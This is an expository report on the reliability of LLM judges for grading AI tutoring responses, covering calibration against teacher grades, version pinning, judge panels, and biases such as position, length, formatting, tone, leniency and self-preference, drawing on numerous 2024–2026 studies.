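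Using judges from several developers can reduce errors particular to one model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how positive or toxic sentences were. Combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 percent. No model was best under every prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four set-ups for toxicity and ninth in two others. An evaluator should therefore test the model and prompt together.

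But different models also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. On essays by English learners, the judges agreed more with one another (average weighted kappa 0.38) than with the human grades (0.18).

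Disagreement between LLM judges is a good reason to consult a teacher, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, even if it increases after a rubric is revised. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human grades made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

The evaluator should also use a fixed, or pinned, version of the model, because an update can change the grades. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed by 19 to 133 points. The largest change was a drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched judges between two evaluations could have mistaken that drop for a decline in its students' writing.

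Pinning a model version works only while the developer keeps it available, and one model became unavailable during the study. As a backup, a team can keep a fixed set of responses with their old grades and have any new version grade them again. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86 percent, but detecting the smallest change required about 100.

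### Oak National Academy's judge

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that publishes lessons for England's national curriculum, built an LLM judge to check the output of Aila, its AI lesson-planning assistant. The judge grades lesson materials, not tutoring dialogue, so its results are weak evidence of how well a judge would grade replies to a confused student. Oak's method of using teachers' grades to improve the judge's prompt would work for either.

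*Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 criteria, 19 scored from 1 to 5 and five marked true or false. They include suitability for the students' age, cultural bias and Americanisms. GPT-4o applied them to 4,985 lessons. The researchers then studied one criterion that often received low scores: whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question were close enough to the right one to test understanding.

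Nineteen teachers scored 311 questions and explained their scores. The judge had scored 75 percent of the questions lower than the teacher did, often because it rated the options as too different in meaning. The teachers cared more about whether the options belonged to the same category, reflected common misconceptions and had similar grammar. The researchers added these points and 11 examples with scores and reasons to the prompt.

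| Judge compared with teacher | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Same score | 19% | 27% |
| Within one point | 50% | 61% |
| Judge's score lower | 75% | 62% |

The revised judge was better but still inaccurate. Its mean squared error of 2.95 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Only one teacher scored each question, so we don't know how closely two teachers would have agreed. Teachers could also skip questions they were unsure about, so the remaining questions may have been easier to score.

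Even the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers tested the revised prompt on the same 311 questions they had used to write it. Some of the 11 examples may have been among those questions, though this could explain at most 11 of the 25 additional exact matches. Testing it on new questions would have shown how much of the gain was real.

One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The options were a constitutional monarchy (the right answer), a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. A teacher gave the question 4, noting that students might not know about socialism when they study the Revolution. The judge's average over ten runs rose from 1.5 with the original prompt to 3.7 with the revised one. The judge's explanation then also listed the socialist option as a flaw, but the reason given was that socialism was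 not prominent at the time. The two scores were close, but the judge's reason did not concern the curriculum. The prompt gave only the key stage, a band of two to four school years, which was not enough to determine what the students had covered.

### A judge trained on human grades

Oak changed only the prompt, not the model. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on human-graded responses until its grades resemble the human ones. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), a free toolkit released in December 2025, supports both approaches. Naeem, Maurya and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 on tutors' replies to students who had made mistakes in mathematics. People had labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four qualities. They used 300 dialogues for development and another 191 for testing.

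| | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | GPT-5, prompted | Prometheus 2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: identifies the mistake | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy: locates the mistake | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy: gives guidance | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy: makes the next step clear | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Average accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Macro-F1 measures how well a judge finds each label without overusing it, and counts rare labels as much as common ones. On this measure, the fine-tuned judge's lead over GPT-5 nearly disappears, partly because the fine-tuned judge tended to label borderline replies "yes". Still, it has only 2 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card, and it roughly matched one of the strongest models of 2025. Burleigh reports a similar result for sorting career questions into categories, where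 a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.81 and the larger GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, had 0.76.

The test favoured the fine-tuned judge because the test dialogues came from the same two collections as the training dialogues, and the same seven language models had written the replies in both. All the dialogues were in English and concerned mistakes in school mathematics, and the judge graded one reply at a time. The results don't show how well it would grade a science explanation, a long dialogue or a new chatbot with a different style. Training a model to grade may not prepare it for an unfamiliar grading task. Prometheus 2 was trained specifically to grade other models' responses, but it came last on this test. It is also an older and fairly small model, so the unfamiliar task may not be the only reason.

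Fine-tuning makes most sense for an evaluator who has thousands of graded responses and expects to keep grading similar ones. A prompted judge is easier to adapt. Adding a criterion such as local relevance requires a new prompt and enough human grades to test the change, whereas a fine-tuned judge would also need new training data.

### Tune, test, then freeze

Whether the judge is prompted or fine-tuned, the evaluator needs two sets of human-graded responses. The first, the calibration set, is for tuning the judge, which can include comparing prompts, reading the disagreements and choosing examples. The second is for testing the finished judge. All responses to the same question should go into the same set, or the judge may be tested on questions it was tuned on.

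The second set is necessary because the best of many prompts looks better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 responses, and each prompt would agree with the teachers 70 percent of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best one would score about 79 percent by luck alone. Real prompts share many errors, which would make the overestimate smaller but not eliminate it.

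The test set should include some deliberately bad responses, such as garbled text or a good answer to a different question, because Šindelář and Bojar found that judges accepted both. The evaluator should also decide in advance how much agreement is enough. If the judge fails and the evaluator uses its errors to revise the prompt, the next test needs new responses because the prompt has been tuned to the old ones.

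Once the judge passes, the evaluator should freeze the prompt, examples, syllabus extract, model version, settings and the rule for "cannot tell". Even a harmless-looking edit can change the pass rate. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges checked answers to difficult exam questions, a more detailed prompt hardly changed their accuracy but made them stricter, and wrongly accepted answers fell from 81 to 52 percent of their errors. An evaluator who made such a change between grading two chatbots would grade the second more harshly.

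## Systematic errors of LLM judges

Freezing a judge's model and prompt keeps its errors consistent across evaluations but doesn't reduce them. Many of these errors are biases, most of which an evaluator can detect by altering one irrelevant feature of the response or prompt and checking whether the grade changes.

### The 80 percent claim

The common claim that LLM judges match human preferences about 80 percent of the time comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and had six chatbots answer them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and either picked the better one or called a tie. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

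Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots, from about 70 percent for closely matched ones to nearly 100 percent for a strong one against a weak one. A developer comparing two versions of the same tutor should expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

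Even a judge that agrees with teachers on 85 percent of comparisons can have a large bias. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and teachers prefer each of them in 50 of 100 pairs. A judge that agrees with the teachers on 85 pairs, but favours chatbot A on the other 15, will report that A won 65 to 35. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, on rating scales, biased judges still produced false differences between systems when their agreement with people was 0.90, and that the problem disappeared only above 0.99.

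Zheng and colleagues also described how LLM judges can favor a response because of its position, because it is long or because the judge wrote it. Their estimates of the size of these biases are out of date, because the judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Claude, but evaluators still use versions of their tests.

### Position

In pairwise grading, a judge may favour whichever response it reads first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two answers of similar quality, and then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65 percent of the pairs and Claude on 24 percent. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this bias comes from the training data or from the way language models process text from left to right, but they tested neither idea.

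Suppose a developer has a judge compare an old and a new version of a tutoring chatbot on 100 questions, in both orders:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New version wins both times | 46 |
| Old version wins both times | 34 |
| The response shown first wins both times | 15 |
| The response shown second wins both times | 5 |

The new version would win 46 + 15 = 61 pairs if it always came first and 46 + 5 = 51 if it always came second. Swapping the order flips 15 + 5 = 20 verdicts, and position bias changes the new version's score by 10 points. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, is to count the flipped verdicts as ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new version scores 56, the average of 61 and 51.

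Some of the 20 flips may be noise. To check, the developer can resend the 100 original prompts unchanged. If 6 verdicts change anyway, the order accounts for only about 14 of the 20 flips. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess. The same subtraction works for nearly every other test in this section.

Counting flips as ties is not always right. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this remedy and others on five judges. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, people had called 24 percent ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4 percent. Judging each pair in both orders and counting flips as ties raised Flash's share to 13 percent and its agreement with people from 63.5 to 68.2 percent. But in a set of trick pairs, one response was always clearly better, so any tie was wrong, and the same method lowered the accuracy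 of all five judges by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. If the developer has planted a mistake in one response of each pair, it makes more sense to have a teacher read the flipped pairs than to count them as ties.

Recent measurements of position bias disagree. Soumik calls it negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that test used pairs of identical responses, which a judge can call a tie. Zheng and colleagues' judges passed the same test in 2023 but were strongly biased when the answers were merely similar. In Soumik's MT-Bench results, swapping the order still turned about 8 to 17 percent of verdicts into ties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that 12 to 15 percent of verdicts flipped for MiniMax's models and 32 percent for a very small Qwen model. The five 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests hardly changed their verdicts.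 A strong current judge may therefore have little position bias, but checking takes only one extra call per pair, and pointwise grading avoids the problem.

### Length and formatting

Many LLM judges favour longer responses even when the extra length adds nothing, perhaps because longer responses are often more complete. To test for this bias, an evaluator can pad the plain response to the loan problem with restatements, such as "In other words, each 100 rupees costs her 10 rupees a year". The padded response's clarity grade should be the same or lower. As a control, the evaluator can delete the sentence that works out the interest, which should lower the grade.

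Soumik ran both kinds of test. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one was a complete answer and the other was the same answer cut to about 40 percent of its length. A third set compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown. The bias scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other:

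| Judge | Length bias | Length bias when the judge reasons first | Formatting bias | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 | 100% |

The direction of length bias differed between judges. Out of 50 pairs, Claude preferred the shorter response in six more than it preferred the longer one. That preference could be due to chance, but the difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same length correction to every judge's grades. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges need their own tests.

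When asked to reason step by step before giving a verdict, four of the five judges shifted towards longer responses and the fifth did not change. Combining reasoning with a rubric and swapped order raised Flash's agreement with people from 63.5 to 71.0 percent but also raised its length bias from 0.24 to 0.36, so overall agreement can improve even as a bias grows.

Newer models also rate longer answers more highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher ranks, but physicians had not finished reviewing them.

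In tutoring, length bias conflicts with the clarity criterion. Three explanations of simple interest where one would do give a ten-year-old more to hold in mind, but a judge biased toward length would raise the grade. The two experts who graded the C++ tutor gave longer responses slightly lower marks, so such a judge would also disagree with them in a consistent direction. If a developer tuned the chatbot to raise the judge's grades, its responses would get longer. A program can count words and new numbers, leaving the judge narrower checks such as vocabulary.

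Formatting bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama, and was generally weakest for creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred the Markdown version of every mathematics answer. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The human sample is very small, and Soumik was one of the two people, but the gap is wide. Reasoning before giving a verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Converting every response to plain text removes the bias but also hides any layout that helps the student.

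### Confidence, authority and tone

LLM judges may also reward answers for sounding reliable, perhaps because text with references and an assured tone usually is more reliable. In 2024 experiments, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that fake references influence both people and LLM judges.

Lukassen and colleagues tested such cues on seven LLM judges and eight classifiers that, like Jev, return only probabilities. They added a fake citation to the worse response in some prompts and to the better one in others, because a judge might favor a response for its citation or penalize it. In other prompts, they stated that most people preferred the worse response, or rewrote a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

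Every classifier was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased but tended to fail on the same prompts. Tone had the largest effect. When the better response had an emotional tone, a typical classifier's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Good tutors often encourage their students, so a judge with this bias could prefer a colder and worse response.

Telling LLM judges to be fair is not enough to prevent bias. The prompt told all eight judges to ignore the order and length of the responses, yet all of them changed verdicts when the responses swapped places. Two safeguards suggested for human graders also suit LLM judges: providing a worked solution, and testing the judge on the same mistake in a confident and a hesitant response. The evaluator can also remove phrases such as "most teachers recommend this method" before the judge grades correctness.

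### Self-preference

A judge that ranks its own model's responses first may be biased, or those responses may be the best. Zheng and colleagues could not tell which was true of GPT-4. It gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, but it also favoured some other models. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with its scores for other models' responses will show false self-preference whenever the other models write worse answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by subtracting a reference grade for each response from the judge's grade.

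Ansari and colleagues compare the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates would have been misleading as a measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competitors, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first. The small Qwen model seldom ranked its own weak answers highly, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

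LLM judges also favored their own model families, ranking answers from their company's two models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

This design still can't show that the other seven judges were right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides stronger evidence of favouritism, because a program could determine the correct verdicts. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. That ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 got 97 percent of all its verdicts right. Among outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where it was zero. The ratio therefore didn't arise only because GPT-5's mistakes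 were harder to spot. For simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios were close to 1.

Some LLM judges do not favour their own responses. Pombal and colleagues found that, on medical conversations, the two Llama judges overrated their own responses less often than those of unrelated models. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38 to +90 percent across judges on one benchmark.

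Researchers also disagree about the cause of self-preference. One theory is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, and their own text is the most predictable. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to length and to how well a judge could identify its own writing. Hiding the models' names does little to reduce the bias. Ansari and colleagues hid them in their main test, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

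To measure a judge's self-preference, an evaluator must first subtract its general leniency. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on chatbots' psychological safety, Gemini gave its own responses an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. But Gemini was also more lenient across all responses, averaging 4.56 compared with 3.86 for the other two together. General leniency accounts for about 0.7 of the one-point gap, which leaves roughly 0.3 for self-preference.

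Self-preference probably affects clarity grades more than correctness grades, since Pombal and colleagues found more of it on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. They also found much more of it in pairwise than in pointwise grading. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a company that made none of the chatbots in the comparison.

### A second judge in SIT-Eval

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) tested tutors with a simulated student who acted out situations such as getting stuck or asking for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each reply against up to 12 teaching rules, but it was also one of the tutors and came first. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the top two tutors. Claude still scored higher, with 84.3 percent against 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

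Claude's lead over Gemini shrank from 9 or 11 points to 5 when the judge was Flash, a model from Gemini's family. The paper concludes that the original gap of five points survived, but its main results show 82 percent for Claude and 73 percent for Gemini, and the averages over five runs were 82 and 71. The ranking looks sound because Claude still won, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. Claude may have favoured its own responses, Flash may have favoured Gemini's, or Flash may just be more lenient on the rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to break. A judge from a third company could help separate these explanations.

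In an earlier test, the Claude judge graded dialogues in which the tutor followed or broke the rules on purpose, and 84.4 percent of its verdicts were correct. Claude had also written those dialogues, so the test provides little evidence of how the judge treats other models' writing.

### Leniency and bunched scores

A lenient judge passes responses that should fail. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias. One possible cause is that developers train chatbots to be agreeable. The bias is easy to overlook when most responses are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain a serious fault, such as a skipped step that leaves the student lost. A judge passes 931 of the 950 good responses and 30 of the 50 faulty ones. It is right 95.1 percent of the time, and its pass rate of 96.1 percent is close to the true 95 percent, but it misses most of the faulty responses.

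The evaluator should report the share of bad responses the judge rejects separately from the share of good ones it accepts. If bad responses are rare, the evaluator can create more by adding known faults to good ones. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decided whether AI agents had finished tasks on a computer, every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. A similar test for tutoring would remove the last step from some correct explanations.

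For questions about diagrams, the evaluator can also remove the picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) replaced images with a black rectangle, so the judges could not verify the responses. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 91 percent of the possible amount, but GPT-5.1 by only 19 percent. A judge that behaves like GPT-5.1 might approve an explanation of a triangle it can't see.

Graded examples help some judges. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well judges assess code for drawing charts, reports that four examples raised the share of failures caught from 64 to 84 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 70 to 83 percent for GPT-5.2. One model trained as a judge did not improve.

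The same judge can be too strict on some criteria and too lenient on others. SIT-Eval's judge was too strict overall, and wrongly reported a broken rule more than twice as often as it missed one. But it was too lenient on three of the 12 rules, so an evaluator needs to measure the direction of the error for each criterion.

Lenient judges often give scores bunched near the top of a rating scale. The judges in *Play Favorites* gave most models average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. Good responses can also cause this, so LLM judges need the same check as human graders, using responses of known quality. Ansari and colleagues' judges gave even the lowest-ranked model, which came last or nearly last in most rankings, about 66 percent of the available points.

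Bunched scores also inflate some measures of agreement. For consistency of tone, the three judges in *aipsy-judge* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 but an intraclass correlation of only 0.28. They gave almost every response a 4 or 5 but differed on which responses were better.

### Prompt wording

An LLM judge can grade the same response differently when its prompt is reworded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, running each 20 times. For several questions, the majority verdict differed between the prompts, so running one prompt many times would not have exposed the problem. The sample is too small to show how common this is. An evaluator can test a judge by rewording the vocabulary check or, more easily, by adding a typo, a line break or a synonym, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does. Rerunning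 the original prompt shows how many of the changes are random.

A judge should grade consistently when the wording changes, but this consistency is little evidence that its grades are correct. On *JudgeSense* (2026), a set of 880 items that tests for it, a judge that always gives the same wrong grade under both wordings gets a perfect score. A judge could also be consistent because it ignores the criterion.

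Reversing the criterion tests whether the judge is applying it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the medical conversations and responses the same but reversed what the rubric asked for. Every verdict should have changed, but only 17 percent did for responses from Gemma and 32 percent for responses from Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. For the loan problem, the evaluator could instruct the judge to pass a response only if it contains an unexplained term the class has not learned. If the plain response still passes, the judge is grading something other than vocabulary.

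If a prompt's wording affects the grades, averaging the grades from three or four versions of the prompt should reduce the effect of any one phrase. The range between versions is also worth reporting, because a new tutor's three-point lead over the old one is inconclusive if rewording the prompt moves the scores by five.

### Why a panel shares its members' errors

Averaging the grades of several judges can cancel out some of these biases. The earlier formula for a grade, q + b + e, becomes q + b + d + e, where b is now the bias that all the judges share and d is the bias of one judge. Averaging reduces the noise e, and it also reduces d when the judges' own biases point in different directions, as self-preference does when each judge favours a different chatbot. It leaves b unchanged. If teachers give the dense response 2 for clarity and three judges give it 4, 4 and 5, the panel's average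 of 4.3 is about as far from the teachers' grade as a single judge's grade would be.

Pombal and colleagues' results fit this account. A committee of judges from five model families showed less self-preference than its members did separately, but still showed some. *Beyond Consensus* reports that majority voting did not correct leniency, which most judges share. Letting a minority of judges veto a pass worked better, but could not catch failures that every judge missed.

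Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges share. Nine models from seven families labelled how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel.

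Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority is not always wrong. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent made one difference between responses look statistically significant (z = 2.03), but it was not significant when each pair of responses was counted only once (z = 1.52).

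LLM judges can also share errors when grading clarity. In five of the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, people had placed the response one level below the top for coherence, but all five LLM judges gave it the top level, "Fully clear and internally consistent throughout."

Teachers should read some of the responses on which the judges agree. Kohli's nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. An evaluator who sent people only the items on which the models disagreed would have missed all 29 errors.

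## How LLM judges compare with teachers on tutoring quality

An LLM judge can pass every test for position, length and self-preference bias and still disagree with teachers about what good tutoring is. To check whether they agree, an evaluator must have both grade the same responses. Seven studies since 2024 have done this or something close to it, with results ranging from negative correlations to perfect agreement. Part of the range is due to the studies grading different things and measuring agreement in different ways. None used only practising schoolteachers as human graders. The graders included researchers, teaching assistants, university students who tutor, and people recruited online who had some teaching experience.

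### An early failure

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* introduced MRBench, a set of 192 mathematics dialogues that stop just after a student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Seven language models and human tutors wrote the next reply, for a total of 1,596 replies. Four people labelled them on eight qualities, such as whether the reply identified the mistake, gave away the answer or made the next step clear. All four had postgraduate degrees in computer science, but the researchers did not require teaching experience. On the 40 dialogues that two people labelled, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.71.

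Two LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then scored the replies from 1 to 3. Most of their correlations with the human labels were negative. For GPT-4's replies, Prometheus 2's correlations ranged from −0.21 for guidance to 0.08 for sounding human. For replies from Phi-3, the weakest tutor, the correlation for identifying the mistake was −0.67.

The paper concludes that the judges were unreliable and suggests that they had learned too little about teaching, but a correlation of −0.67 means that the judge could often tell good replies from bad ones and numbered them in the opposite order. A judge that knew nothing about teaching would have a correlation near zero. The prompt may have caused the reversal, because it assigned 1 to "yes" and 3 to "no", and a model may treat a higher number as more of a quality. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the scores for sounding human, which used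 the same scale and had slightly positive correlations. The correlations for GPT-4's replies were close to zero, probably because people had passed 94 percent of them for identifying the mistake, compared with 29 percent of Phi-3's, which left little variation for a judge to match.

These figures are therefore a poor measure of how well even those two models could grade. An evaluator who finds a strongly negative correlation should first check whether the judge is using the scale backwards, by having it score one obviously good reply and one obviously bad one. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead of a number avoids the problem.

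### High agreement after four workshops

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM tutors teach differently when told, for example, that a student is an immigrant. They needed an LLM judge to grade thousands of dialogues, so they first checked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, against human graders. Three researchers who work on AI in education labelled 180 tutor messages from 18 dialogues in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

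| Question about the tutor's message | Alpha among the three people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does it correct the student gently? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Does it address the student's mistake? | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Does it give away any of the answer? | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Does it set a useful smaller step? | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Does it leave the student real work to do? | 0.81 | 0.79 |

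This is the highest agreement in any of the seven studies. Before the final grading, the three graders held four workshops to discuss their disagreements and revise the rubric. The revised rubric is unusually specific. For example, to decide whether a message sets a useful step, the grader checks whether it contains a question or task, whether that task is specific, whether the tutor answers it in the same message, and whether it moves the student towards the solution. The graders then worked independently and made no further changes to the rubric.

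However, the paper says the rubric was refined in workshops using disagreements on 18 dialogues with 180 messages, apparently the same ones used to measure agreement. If so, the rubric was tested on the dialogues it was revised to fit, and agreement on new dialogues would probably be lower, as with Oak's revised prompt.

One of the judge's remaining errors was to give a tutor credit for a question the tutor had already answered. In a chemistry dialogue, the tutor gave the student the term "supercritical fluid", asked whether the student could recall why it has that name, and then explained that the substance has passed a critical point. The human graders ruled that the message set no useful step and left the student no real work. The judge passed it on both criteria, although under the rubric a question the tutor answers does not count. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge was responding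 to the question mark and the words "Can you recall". In the loan problem, the equivalent would be "How many hundreds are there in 50,000? There are 500."

Zhao and colleagues argue that this error does not affect their comparison of student groups, because it raises both groups' scores equally. That is true only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both. If it did so more often for students described as immigrants, those students would get less practice, and the judge's scores would not show the difference. The judge would also overrate any chatbot that often answers its own questions. A possible remedy is to have the judge quote the tutor's question and then the answer, if the message contains one. The evaluator can test this remedy by planting self-answered questions among the responses.

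### Similar rankings, different gaps

An LLM judge may rank tutors correctly but misjudge how much they differ in quality. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) studied a programming tutor that is supposed to ask questions instead of giving answers. Five versions of the tutor replied to students' explanations of lines of Java code. Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course graded 200 replies, 40 from each version, from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. The judge, MiniMax-M2.7, graded the same replies and some others. The teaching assistants' averages below are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

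| Version of the tutor | Teaching assistants | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question about the likely gap | 4.65 | 4.66 |
| Asks for an explanation in the student's own words | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| Chooses between those two | 4.66 | 4.52 |
| Gives the answer | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Replies without seeing the student's explanation | 3.92 | 2.82 |

Gai and colleagues report that the assistants graded replies 0.27 points higher than the judge did on average. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last row, so subtracting 0.27 from every human grade would create new disagreements. The judge gave much lower grades than the assistants to replies that ignored what the student had said. This fits the rubric, which is about how well the reply diagnoses the student's explanation. The assistants may have given credit for a sensible question about the code anyway. Both approaches are defensible, but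 they give different estimates of how much a tutor gains from reading the student's explanation. The gain was 0.74 points in the assistants' grades and 1.70 in the judge's.

The assistants' and the judge's grades had a rank correlation of 0.57 across individual replies. Both could see which version had produced each reply. This may have helped them agree, since a label indicating that the tutor had not seen the explanation gives any grader a reason to mark the reply down.

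In another study, the judge made a gap look smaller. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested JAMN Bot, which answers university students' questions about the policy on postponing exams, so its results are only indirect evidence about tutoring. Three raters and GPT-5.4 scored the bot's answers to 43 questions on a 0–2 scale for correctness and groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer).

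The average groundedness scores were almost identical, at 1.63 from the human raters and 1.67 from the LLM judge, but the kappa between them was only 0.40. The judge was more lenient on correctness, averaging 1.44 against the humans' 1.24, with a kappa of 0.14. Pairs of human raters agreed much more closely, with average kappas of 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness, even though the judge was compared with the median of the three raters, which is an easier target.

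The deployed chatbot used a compressed model that is cheaper to run. When the researchers tested the uncompressed model, the human average for correctness rose by 0.19, to 1.43. The judge's average rose by only about 0.04, to 1.48 over three runs. A university relying on the judge would have concluded that the cheaper set-up was almost as good. The judge was too lenient mainly towards the worse answers, which makes a weak chatbot look closer to a strong one. The two set-ups also differed in hosting and some software, so compression may not have caused the whole difference in scores.

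### When a generous judge looks accurate

Agreement can also depend on how good the graded material is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), whose paper is titled *Judging the Judges* like Soumik's, had three models rate 12 science curriculum units from 0 to 3 on nine rubric items. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each rating.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings the experts accepted | Written reasons the experts accepted |
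|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% |

The researchers had chosen units of recognised quality, so a model that gave every unit a 3 would have done well, and Gemini gave almost every unit a 3. Because of this same prevalence problem, the results don't show which model would identify a weak unit. The experts also saw each rating before judging it, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it, as the suggested marks did with the Greek teachers.

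The experts accepted most of Claude's reasons but rejected most of its scores. A teacher who checks an LLM judge by reading its explanations could easily miss that its scores are too low.

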